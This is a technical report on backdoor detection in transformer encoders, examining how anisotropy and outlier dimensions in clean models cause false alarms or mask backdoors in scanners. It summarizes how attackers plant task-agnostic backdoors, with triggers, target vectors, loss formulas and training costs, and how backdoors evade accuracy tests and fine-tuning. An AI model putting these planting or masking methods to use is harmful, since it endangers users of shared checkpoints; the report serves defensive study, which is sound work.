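# Anisotropy and outlier dimensions as confounders when scanning transformer encoders for backdoors

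## Transformer encoders and the backdoors planted in them

A transformer encoder is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, which other programs use to sort, search or label the text. BERT and RoBERTa are well-known examples. Training an encoder from scratch is expensive, so most users download a checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) from a public repository such as Hugging Face and adapt it to their own task. Anyone can upload a checkpoint there, and it may have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger.

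Scanners try to find backdoors before a checkpoint is deployed. Many look for vectors that cluster more tightly than expected, or for units that behave abnormally. Clean encoders also show both signs. They give unrelated texts vectors that point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, and a few coordinates of those vectors, called outlier dimensions, are far larger than the rest. A scanner might therefore mistake these normal properties for a backdoor, or miss a backdoor because they mask it. No published study appears to have measured how often either error happens, so any estimate has to combine separate research on clean and backdoored encoders.

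### From text to output vector

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. Each token gets a starting vector of d numbers, where d is 768 in the base model and 1,024 in the large one. These vectors pass through 12 layers in the base model and 24 in the large one. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately.

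The last layer produces one vector per token. Classifiers usually take the vector at [CLS], which has drawn on the whole text, as the output vector that represents the text. A small network called the classification head maps this vector to a label such as "spam" or "not spam". (BERT also has a small layer, the pooler, between the [CLS] vector and the head.) Users usually adapt the model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training the head and the encoder together on labelled examples.

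Each attention step and each feed-forward step in BERT ends with layer normalization. For a vector x with coordinates x₁ to x_d, it computes

yᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's d coordinates, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γᵢ and the bias βᵢ are learned weights, one pair for each coordinate, and they are the same for every token of every text. For example, the vector (2, 4, 4, 6) has mean 4 and variance 2, so the fraction comes to about (−1.4, 0, 0, 1.4). This is also the output if every scale is 1 and every bias is 0. If the fourth scale is 5 instead, the last coordinate becomes about 7, much larger than the others. A large bias adds the same large amount to its coordinate whatever the text. BERT's output vector is the direct result of a step like this, so the learned scales and biases affect every vector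 a scanner reads.

To compare two vectors u and v, most of this literature uses cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. It depends only on the vectors' directions, and a coordinate with very large values can determine a vector's direction almost alone.

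### How an attacker plants a backdoor without knowing the task

Older backdoors tied a trigger to a label, so that a spam filter, for example, would classify any email containing the trigger as "not spam". An attacker who poisons a general-purpose encoder cannot do this, because the labels do not exist yet. A task-agnostic backdoor instead ties the trigger to an output vector. Whatever head the victim later adds receives nearly the same vector for every text containing the trigger, and so gives all those texts the same label.

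*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes the recipe in most detail. The attacker starts from a clean checkpoint, chooses some triggers, such as "cf" or "serendipity", and assigns each one a target vector, the output vector that the trigger should produce. (The papers call it a predefined vector, PV, or a predefined output representation, POR.) The attacker then makes two copies of the checkpoint, freezes one as a reference and trains the other. On clean text, the loss penalizes any difference between the two copies' vectors, token by token, so the trained copy still behaves normally. On text with a trigger, the loss pulls the [CLS] vector towards the target and keeps the other tokens' vectors close to the reference copy's. Shen and colleagues used 20,000 poisoned samples for each of nine triggers plus 100,000 clean samples, and inserted the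 trigger five times at random positions in each poisoned sample. After training, the attacker discards the reference copy and publishes the other, which has the same architecture as a clean model.

Wei, Meng and colleagues, in *LMSanitator*, put the whole family of attacks into one formula. The attacker looks for weights θ that minimize

λₑ · (average effectiveness loss on triggered text) + λᵤ · (average utility loss on clean text)

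where the effectiveness loss measures the distance from the target vector, the utility loss measures damage to normal behaviour, and the two λ's set the balance. The cost is low. Wei and colleagues poisoned a RoBERTa-base model in under 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

Three attacks of this kind recur in the scanning literature:

- POR, the attack of Shen and colleagues, protects normal behaviour with the frozen reference copy.
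- NeuBA, from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, has no reference copy and simply adds the backdoor loss to the ordinary pretraining loss.
- BToP, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, also keeps the pretraining loss but ties the trigger to the vector at the mask token, because prompt-based classifiers read their answer off the word predicted there.

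An attacker cannot know in advance which label a target vector will produce, because that depends on the classification head the victim trains. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with different random seeds, the same trigger produced different labels. Attackers therefore usually plant several triggers with target vectors that are far apart. Shen and colleagues reason that if a linear head computes W·V + B for a target V, then it computes −W·V + B for −V, which is as close to the reversed output as the attacker can get without changing the head.

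In practice the targets are patterns of +1 and −1. Xu and colleagues took the six ways of arranging two +1s and two −1s in four places and repeated each one 256 times to fill RoBERTa-large's 1,024 coordinates. Papers often describe such sets as orthogonal, which is only roughly right. Among those six patterns, 12 of the 15 pairs are orthogonal and the other three are exact opposites. Shen and colleagues' two schemes are further from it:

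| Scheme | Pattern | Cosine similarity between targets |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | six balanced patterns of four signs, repeated | 0 or −1 |
| POR-1 (nine triggers) | eight blocks that flip one at a time, from all −1 to all +1 | 0.75 for neighbours, down to −1 for the two ends |
| POR-2 (eight triggers) | every sign combination of three blocks | 1/3, −1/3 or −1 |

These similarities can be calculated from the published patterns. They matter for any scanner that relies on different triggers producing well-separated vectors, because two neighbouring POR-1 targets are more alike than many pairs of unrelated clean texts. The closeness also reduces the share of labels the attacker can reach. On a four-class news task, POR-1's triggers reached 75% of the labels on average, and POR-2's reached 95%.

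Training does not reproduce the target vectors exactly. Wei and colleagues compared the vector they designed with the one their backdoored RoBERTa-base produced. The values differed, but their signs matched, even after the model was adapted to a task.

### Why testing the model does not reveal it

A backdoored encoder performs well on ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' NeuBA version of BERT scored 93.2% on a standard sentiment test, against 93.6% for the clean model, and the two scored the same on spam detection. Shen and colleagues likewise concluded that it is hard to detect a backdoor from a model's accuracy.

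Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Rare triggers seldom occur in the victim's data, so fine-tuning does little to counteract them. When Zhang and colleagues chose triggers that did occur in the fine-tuning data, the attack's average success rate on the spam task fell below 20%. Higher learning rates also weakened the backdoor but risked reducing accuracy on clean text.

The practical strength of these attacks is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 90% for NeuBA on every label they tested, but they took the best result for each label across random seeds. Shen and colleagues downloaded the NeuBA model from Hugging Face, inserted each trigger at the start of the text, and got an average success rate of 31%, with one trigger at 98.7% and the rest at 30% or less. Their own attack averaged 78.3% in the same comparison.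 A scanner's test set may therefore include models whose backdoors barely work, and missing one of those is a different kind of failure from missing a strong backdoor.

### What the defender has to work with

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender who has the suspect encoder's full weights and architecture and a small stock of clean text. The defender does not know whether the encoder has a backdoor, and has no trigger, target vector or poisoned data. There are also no task labels, because the encoder does not yet have a task. Wei and colleagues' scanner uses only 2,000 clean sentences.

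A scanner reduces a checkpoint to one or more scores and flags it if a score crosses a threshold, which someone has to choose. Wei and colleagues found that different architectures needed different settings, so they trained five backdoored models of each architecture to tune them. A defender who has only sentences would first have to train backdoored models to do the same.

A scanner's false alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags, and its detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags. Moving the threshold to detect more backdoored models also raises the false alarm rate, so neither rate means much alone.

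The results of Wei and colleagues show why it pays to keep the two apart, and to keep architectures apart as well. These are their counts for the version of the scanner that reads the [CLS] vector, with the POR and NeuBA models added together:

| Architecture | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
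| RoBERTa-large | 7 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Pooled, these results give a false alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of about 92%. Those rates are respectable on a test set that is half backdoored, but backdoors are presumably much rarer in a public repository. If one checkpoint in a thousand were backdoored, a scan of 10,000 would catch about nine of the ten backdoored checkpoints and flag roughly 1,000 clean ones, so about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Zhao and colleagues report much better figures for their scanner, with no false alarms on 15 clean models and one miss among 436 backdoored ones, but 15 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent.

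The same scanner, already tuned for each architecture, flagged none of the clean BERT-base models but 15% of the clean RoBERTa-base ones, which suggests that something about clean RoBERTa-base models causes false positives. Wei and colleagues link these errors to how easily the scanner's search converges on models of different sizes. They did not test whether anisotropy or outlier dimensions contributed.

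### Mimicry and masking

A confounder, in this setting, is a benign property of a model that moves the scanner's score. It can do harm in either direction.

A benign property of a model can mislead a backdoor scanner in two ways. In mimicry, the property raises a clean model's score and the scanner flags the model, which increases the false alarm rate. In masking, it lowers a backdoored model's score and the scanner misses the model, which reduces the detection rate. A doorway check that turns away anyone whose temperature reads above 37.5 °C can make the same two errors, because healthy people differ in their normal temperature. It may turn away a healthy person who naturally runs warm and admit someone with a fever who naturally runs cool, since two degrees above a low baseline can still read as normal.

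A single property, such as body temperature in this example, can cause both false alarms and missed cases, and changing the cutoff cannot reduce both at once. A higher cutoff flags fewer healthy people who run warm but misses more people with fevers. Measuring each person's temperature against their usual one would help.

Zhao and colleagues found that texts sharing a trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a backdoored BERT, a near-identity known as collapse. But texts without a trigger already averaged 0.64 in a clean BERT. A scanner that treats high similarity as suspicious therefore has a baseline well above zero even on a clean model, and that baseline may vary between clean checkpoints.

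The closest result to a direct measurement of mimicry, in which a harmless difference between checkpoints sets off a backdoor scanner, comes from small generative language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scanned these models by looking at how fine-tuning had changed their weights. The unadjusted statistic flagged 2 of 6 clean models because of a mismatch in training recipe. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight change to the typical size among clean models, the scanner flagged none of the 6 and still caught every backdoor. Six models is a tiny sample, and the size of a weight change is not the geometry of an encoder's vectors.

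## Anisotropy in the vectors of clean encoders

If an encoder's vectors pointed in all directions equally often, the cosine similarities between unrelated texts would scatter around zero by roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates (*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, 2026). For 768 coordinates, that is about 0.04. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.64 for a clean BERT is far outside that range.

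Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gave the definition of anisotropy that most later work uses. For a given layer, it is the expected cosine similarity between two word occurrences picked at random:

A = E[cos(f(x), f(y))]

Here x and y are words in different contexts, and f(x) is the layer's vector for x. A value of 0 means no direction is favoured on average, and a value of 1 means all vectors point the same way.

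Ethayarajh measured anisotropy in three pretrained models: BERT-base, the text generator GPT-2, and ELMo, an older recurrent network. The sentences came from public sentence-similarity tests, in which the same words recur in different contexts. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five contexts and estimated each layer's anisotropy from 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors.

Every layer above the input layer was anisotropic in all three models, and deeper layers were generally more so. In GPT-2, the average similarity stayed around 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until any two words in the last layer were almost perfectly similar. In BERT, however, the second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than the last. A scanner's baseline therefore depends on which layer it reads, even within the same checkpoint.

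Ethayarajh also explained that a raw similarity means little without such a baseline. Suppose a word's vectors in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word's vector hardly changes with context. If random words average 0.99, its own vectors are less alike than those of two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average before interpreting any other similarity.

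### A shared mean, unequal variance and a narrow cone

Researchers use "anisotropy" for three properties that often, but not always, occur together. The vectors may have a nonzero mean, so they all share a common component. Their variance may be much larger along some directions than others. Or they may lie in a narrow cone, all within a small angle of one axis.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to distinguish the three. Each row of this table describes an imaginary encoder that produces each of four vectors equally often. The last column gives the expected cosine similarity of two vectors drawn independently from that encoder.

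| Vectors | Mean | Variance along each axis | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1), (9, −1) | (10, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.99 |
| (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1) | (0, 0) | 100 and 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3), (4, −3), (−2, 3), (−2, −3) | (1, 0) | 9 and 9 | 0.02 |

The first encoder has a shared mean and a narrow cone, but its variance is perfectly even. The second has very uneven variance but no cone, because half of its vectors point left and half right, so the similarities near +1 and −1 cancel out. The third has a shared mean, but it is too short relative to the scatter around it to form a cone. Only a narrow cone without a shared mean is impossible, because vectors that all lean the same way cannot average to zero.

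In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) cite a finding by Cai and colleagues that transformer vectors are isotropic locally but not across the whole space. Ding and colleagues then tested several methods that force the whole space to be isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. Publishers of clean encoders therefore have little reason to train anisotropy away, and anyone scanning encoders should expect to find it in clean ones.

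### How large the shared mean has to be

A simple model connects the shared mean to the similarities that a scanner computes. Write each text's vector as v = m + e, where m is the average vector over many texts and e is the remainder, or noise, that is particular to one text. The noise averages to zero by construction. For two unrelated texts with noise e and e′, the dot product is

v · v′ = |m|² + m · e + m · e′ + e · e′

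The last three terms average to zero, which leaves |m|². The squared length of a vector averages |m|² + E|e|², where E|e|² is the average squared length, or energy, of the noise. As long as the vectors do not differ much in length, it follows that

expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + E|e|²)

Solving for the ratio of the two energies gives |m|² / E|e|² = A / (1 − A), where A is the expected cosine. Zhao and colleagues' value of A is 0.64, so the shared mean has about 1.8 times (0.64 / 0.36) the energy of the part that varies between texts, and is about 1.3 times as long.

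The same model gives the cone's width. A typical vector's cosine with m is the square root of A. When A is 0.64, the cosine is 0.8 and the vector lies about 37° from the common axis, so the cone is hardly narrow. When A is 0.95, the angle shrinks to 13°.

The scale is also very uneven. Raising the average similarity from 0.50 to 0.55 takes about a fifth more energy in the mean, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes more than double the energy. Two clean encoders that score 0.95 and 0.98 may therefore differ a lot in geometry.

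Subtracting m from every vector leaves only the noise, and two independent noise vectors have an expected cosine of about zero. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, cite a finding by Biś and colleagues (2021) that this subtraction makes language models' vectors almost perfectly isotropic. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to zero whatever the shape of the remaining noise. In the second row of the table, for example, the mean is zero but the variance is a hundred times larger along one axis than along the other.

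### IsoScore against mean cosine

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, make this objection in general form. They define isotropy as equal variance in every direction, so by their definition the mean is irrelevant, and a measure that changes with the mean does not measure isotropy. To compute their alternative, IsoScore, they rotate the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, list the variances λ₁ to λ_d along the new axes, and measure how far that list is from a list of equal values. Their formula simplifies to

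IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), with k = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

k is an effective number of dimensions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, k is 10. IsoScore is 0 when all variance lies along one line and 1 when variance is equal in every direction. In the table above, the first and third encoders score 1. The second has k = 101² / 10,001, or about 1.02, and scores 0.02. By mean cosine, however, the first encoder is more anisotropic than the second.

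Rudman and colleagues compared average cosine similarity with IsoScore on artificial data. They generated points with equal variance in ten dimensions and moved the mean away from zero. The average cosine similarity approached 1, which would suggest strong anisotropy, while IsoScore stayed at 1, its value for perfect isotropy. They then measured the layers of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. Every model had an IsoScore below 0.18, and the deeper layers did not score significantly lower than the early ones, which contradicts the earlier finding, based on cosine similarity, that deeper layers are more anisotropic.

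Mean cosine does not measure how evenly variance is spread across dimensions, but a measure that leaves out the shared mean cannot replace it, because the mean affects any scanner that compares vectors by cosine. The shared mean sets the average similarity of unrelated texts, while k, the effective number of dimensions, sets how widely the similarities scatter once the mean is subtracted. If the remaining noise vectors of different texts are independent, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly 1/√k.

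If variance is spread evenly across 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between unrelated texts has a standard deviation of 0.04. With k = 50 effective dimensions, a realistic value for BERT-base, the standard deviation is 0.14. A similarity of 0.3 between two unrelated texts would then be about two standard deviations above zero instead of eight, so a scanner that looks for unusually similar pairs would find some by chance. These figures follow from the statistical model, and nobody has measured them on a scanner.

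Rudman and colleagues found much lower average cosines than earlier studies had. They attribute the gap to sampling noise, since they used 250,000 pairs and some earlier work used only 1,000. But sampling noise cannot explain a large gap. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Differences in the text or the exact models seem more likely explanations.

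A defender with 2,000 clean sentences, as in Wei and colleagues' setting, can form 1,000 separate pairs and estimate the average well enough. The same sentences are enough to estimate k when k is small. For roughly normal data, an estimate from N texts is about k / (1 + k/N), so with 2,000 sentences a true k of 50 would be estimated as about 49.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Ethayarajh compared vectors of single words, but most scanners read one vector per text. The same encoder can give considerably different cosines in the two cases. Suppose a token's vector is the sum of the shared mean, a part common to all tokens of its text, and a part specific to the token, with energies of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Two tokens from different texts then have an expected cosine of 0.4. If the token-specific parts are independent, averaging 20 tokens into one text vector divides the energy of the third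 part by about 20 and leaves the first two unchanged. The expected cosine between two text vectors is then 0.4 / 0.62, or about 0.65.

Two studies give values for whole texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 models on English sentences from seven datasets. *MoganBert-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) compared four Turkish encoders on the same 400 sentences. Three use the ModernBERT architecture, a recent redesign of BERT, and the fourth, BERTurk, is an ordinary BERT. In both studies, the vectors below are averages over a text's tokens. The energy ratio comes from the mean-plus-noise model.

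| Encoder | Mean cosine | Energy of mean ÷ energy of noise | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.8 | 0.068 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.2 | 0.064 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.907 | 10 | 0.021 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 21 | 0.029 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 2.3 | 0.118 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.222 |
| BERTurk (Turkish) | 0.785 | 3.6 | – |
| ModernBERT-TR (Turkish) | 0.923 | 12 | – |
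| TabiBERT (Turkish) | 0.941 | 16 | – |
| MoganBERT-TR (Turkish) | 0.984 | 62 | – |

Average similarity in clean encoders covers almost the entire scale. A rule that treats an average above 0.9 as suspicious would flag RoBERTa-base, ELECTRA-base and all three ModernBERT-style models. The same rule could miss a large change in an encoder like all-mpnet-base, whose vectors could become far more similar to each other than normal without their average coming near 0.9.

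The two measures also give conflicting results on real models. E5-large, which was trained for search, has a higher mean cosine than BERT-base but nearly twice the IsoScore, so its vectors share a larger common component but spread more evenly around it. Training settings can produce such a component intentionally or by accident. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* reports that 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard similarity test had a cosine of at least 0.8 with an E5 model, and links this to the temperature of 0.01 in the training loss.

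The difference among the Turkish encoders is almost entirely in the mean. Yılmaz and colleagues also report effective rank, another estimate of how many directions the vectors use, and it is similar for all four encoders (118 to 127). But under the mean-plus-noise model, the shared mean of MoganBERT-TR has about 17 times as much energy, relative to the noise, as that of BERTurk.

Yılmaz and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that BERTurk's lower value is a side effect of next-sentence prediction. In this part of BERT's original training, the model predicts from the [CLS] vector whether two passages belong together. The English models are consistent with this explanation. BERT-base and multilingual BERT were trained this way and have mean cosines around 0.5, while RoBERTa and ELECTRA were not and are above 0.9. But these models also differ in their data, training length and other objectives,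 so the pattern is only weak evidence.

The table has no values for the [CLS] vector, which many scanners read. There are two reasons to expect this vector to behave differently. First, every text starts with the same token in the same position, so the average similarity of [CLS] at the input is exactly 1, and it can only vary between texts through attention to the other tokens. Second, as Yılmaz and colleagues point out, in an encoder without next-sentence prediction the training loss never acts directly on [CLS], because the model never has to predict a masked word there. The geometry of [CLS] in a clean RoBERTa or ModernBERT is therefore a by-product of training on other positions, and a defender has to measure it on the checkpoints in question.

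### Why clean encoders are anisotropic

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) gave an early explanation based on rare words in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They studied word embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's vocabulary. Many models also use these embeddings at the output, where they score each candidate word by the dot product of its embedding with a hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts. Each training step pulls the correct word's embedding towards the hidden state and pushes all the others away. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its embedding away, and the embeddings of rare words end up together on the side opposite the hidden states.

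Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for words that never occur. The embedding of such a word grows without limit if some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Such a direction exists exactly when the hidden states do not surround the origin, and they argue that layer normalization makes this likely.

The proof thus assumes that hidden states already lie to one side of the origin, and from this it explains why word embeddings crowd together. An encoder's output vectors are themselves hidden states, so the theorem does not explain why they lie to one side.

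Godey and colleagues tested whether anisotropy depends on rare words. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary, but they were also anisotropic, seemingly more so than word-based models. In speech transformers, every layer of every model had an average similarity of at least 0.2. Most convolutional image networks, which have no self-attention, were close to isotropic.

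Godey and colleagues also fed random input to an untrained transformer block and added the same vector to every token. At every strength of this shared vector, the outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were. Stronger versions also made attention sharper, meaning that it concentrated on fewer tokens. In saved stages of a BERT training run, the vectors that attention compares developed shared directions as attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues conclude that training favours sharp attention, which brings anisotropy with it. However, the training evidence comes from one run of one model and does not show which of the two causes the other.

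Some transformers show little or no anisotropy, so "inherent" is too strong a word. Godey and colleagues found that MiT, an image transformer, was nearly isotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia language models are isotropic and that their final layer normalization had adapted during training in a way that produces isotropy.

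That last step can also make a difference in BERT, because its learned biases βᵢ are added directly to the shared mean. Two encoders with identical layers before that step could have quite different average similarities.

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) examines what the shared mean does in text generators. In Phi-2, the mean serves as a reference level that keeps most units in the feed-forward steps switched off. Removing the component along the mean at one layer made about nine times as many units fire strongly, while removing the same amount along a random direction had little effect. The same arrangement developed in a small model trained with attention disabled, so attention may not be necessary for it, although Tuomi reports only one such run. If encoders work similarly, a defender can safely subtract the mean from finished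 output vectors, but removing it inside the network would damage the model.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation, also based on word frequency. They argue that the embeddings of frequent words stay close to fixed points during training, which hides the curvature of the surface the vectors lie on, and that training then strengthens the few directions along which the surface is flat. In both encoders and text generators, such directions received an unusually large share of the training updates. This explanation would account for unequal variance more readily than for a shared mean.

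The link between a word's frequency and how far it moved was also weakest in the encoders. Across text generators, more frequent words moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5. For the two sizes of the encoder EuroBERT, the correlation was about −0.2 and +0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's high masking rate and balanced mix of languages weakened the link.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to remove anisotropy. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) added a term rewarding isotropy to the fine-tuning loss of ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT. The term mainly changed the early layers, and the later layers, which scanners usually read, remained highly anisotropic.

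Pretraining choices have a clearer influence. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger training batches consistently raised effective rank, while lowering weight decay, the setting that keeps weights small, substantially reduced it. Neither change had a consistent effect on performance.

Yılmaz and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two encoders with the same architecture, data and number of steps. One learned only to fill in masked words, and the other spent the first quarter of its training predicting the next word. A single direction held 28.1% of the variance in the first encoder and 11.9% in the second, and the mean cosines were 0.973 and 0.960, respectively. Simple classifiers trained on the two encoders' vectors were about equally accurate, so comparing accuracy on those tasks would not have revealed the difference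 in geometry.

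## Outlier dimensions, rogue dimensions and massive activations

In BERT, RoBERTa and several related models, one or two of the encoder's 768 coordinates account for most of its shared mean. These coordinates often also have unusual weights and extreme values. Researchers have called them outlier dimensions, rogue dimensions or massive activations, depending on what they measured. The names are based on different tests, and a coordinate can pass one and fail another, although later papers tend to treat the names as near-synonyms.

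### Three tests

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identifies outlier dimensions from the model's weights alone, using the learned scales and biases of the layer normalization at the end of each layer. A coordinate is an outlier dimension if, in at least half of the layers, its scale is at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean scale and its bias is at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean bias. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, at positions 308 and 381 (counting from zero).

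Kovaleva and colleagues list these weights for BERT-base, so the test is easy to repeat. Coordinate 308 passes the test in 8 of the 12 layers and coordinate 381 in 7. But many of the weights that pass are unusually small. The scale at 381 is below average in every layer, and the scale at 308 is below average in the first seven layers and the last. A search for large scales would therefore miss both coordinates in the last layer, whose output many scanners use. In that layer, 308 has the smallest scale of all 768 coordinates and the largest bias, while the bias at 381 is ordinary.

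On average, about ten scales per layer of BERT-base lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution would produce two. The requirement of half the layers excludes most of them. The cutoffs are partly a matter of judgement. Kovaleva and colleagues relaxed them to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) instead added the condition that removing the coordinate must reduce the model's accuracy on a test task by at least five times the usual amount.

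Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, identify rogue dimensions from the vectors by splitting the cosine between u and v into one term per coordinate. The term for coordinate i is uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Its average over many random pairs is the coordinate's contribution to anisotropy, and dividing that by the average cosine gives the coordinate's share. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%. Timkey and van Schijndel call the few coordinates that dominate the sum rogue, but set no numerical cutoff.

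A massive activation is a single extreme value. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) cite a 2024 definition that counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Such values appear at the same few coordinates whatever the text, but only at a few tokens, mostly the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop. Small models show the same pattern at lower magnitudes, so McClendon and colleagues drop the thresholds and track the largest value.

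In RoBERTa, the first two tests pick out the same coordinates. The outlier dimensions are 77 and 588. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, collected about 3.6 million token vectors from RoBERTa-base and found that coordinate 588 had the largest value in every one, while 77 had the smallest in 88%. After they set both to zero, the vectors were close to isotropic. (In their BERT-base, the extreme coordinate was 557, and different releases of one model can differ in this way.)

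The tests can give different results for the same coordinate. In the last layer of XLNet, a text model with the same width as BERT-base, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the other 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinate 667 is therefore an extreme rogue dimension, but it would not count as a massive activation. Its average is only about 350 times the median magnitude, if the other values are roughly normal, and it is large at ordinary tokens throughout the text.

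### One coordinate's share of the cosine

How large does one coordinate have to be to dominate a cosine? Suppose 767 coordinates vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one further coordinate always equals r. The expected cosine of two such vectors is about

r² / (r² + 767)

This is only 0.12 at r = 10, but it reaches 0.5 at about r = 28 and 0.9 at about r = 83. One coordinate can therefore produce strong anisotropy by itself, but only if it is dozens of times larger than the rest.

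XLNet's coordinate 667 is far beyond that point. It adds 180² = 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and the other 767 coordinates add about 767 × 0.77² = 455. The expected cosine is then 32,400 / 32,855, or about 0.99. Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.884 in that layer, so the coordinate cannot be close to 180 for every token. If it were near zero for 5% of tokens, about a tenth of all token pairs would have a cosine near zero, and the average would fall to about 0.89.

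Timkey and van Schijndel computed the shares from 500,000 random token pairs drawn from 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. The table gives their results for several late layers and two older models, Word2Vec and GloVe, which assign each word one fixed vector. For the last column, they deleted the top coordinate, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and calculated how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explain.

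| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
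| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

The last two columns measure different effects. In the example above, a coordinate that always equals 28 adds about 0.5 to every cosine, which shifts a scanner's baseline but does not change which pairs are more alike. If the coordinate is +28 for half of the texts and −28 for the other half, the average cosine is zero. Each pair then scores about +0.5 if its two texts have the same sign and about −0.5 if they don't, so this coordinate determines which texts look alike. The other 767 coordinates explain only about 0.1% of the variance in the cosines.

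GPT-2's top coordinate is mostly of the first kind, and the one in layer 11 of BERT is largely of the second. Two tokens with high cosine similarity in that layer may share little beyond a similar value at one coordinate. BERT's last layer is less extreme, but the other 767 coordinates still explain only about a fifth of the variance. RoBERTa has a second large coordinate with a 26% share, and deleting the top three coordinates lowers the variance explained from 57% to 30%.

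These values depend heavily on a token's position. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue coordinates take distinctive values at the first position and at full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, pairs of vectors at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.56 for pairs at other positions. The first position normally holds RoBERTa's start token, its counterpart to [CLS]. So, at least up to the second-to-last layer, a clean RoBERTa can give unrelated texts almost the same vector at the position that many scanners read.

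### What removing the coordinates does

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether the outlier dimensions matter by setting their scales and biases to zero in every layer, which makes these coordinates zero in the layer's output. They measured how well the models filled in masked words in Wikipedia text. For comparison, they did the same to the same number of ordinary coordinates, chosen at random 1,000 times. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions.

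| Model | Weights set to zero | Intact model | Random coordinates removed | Outlier dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
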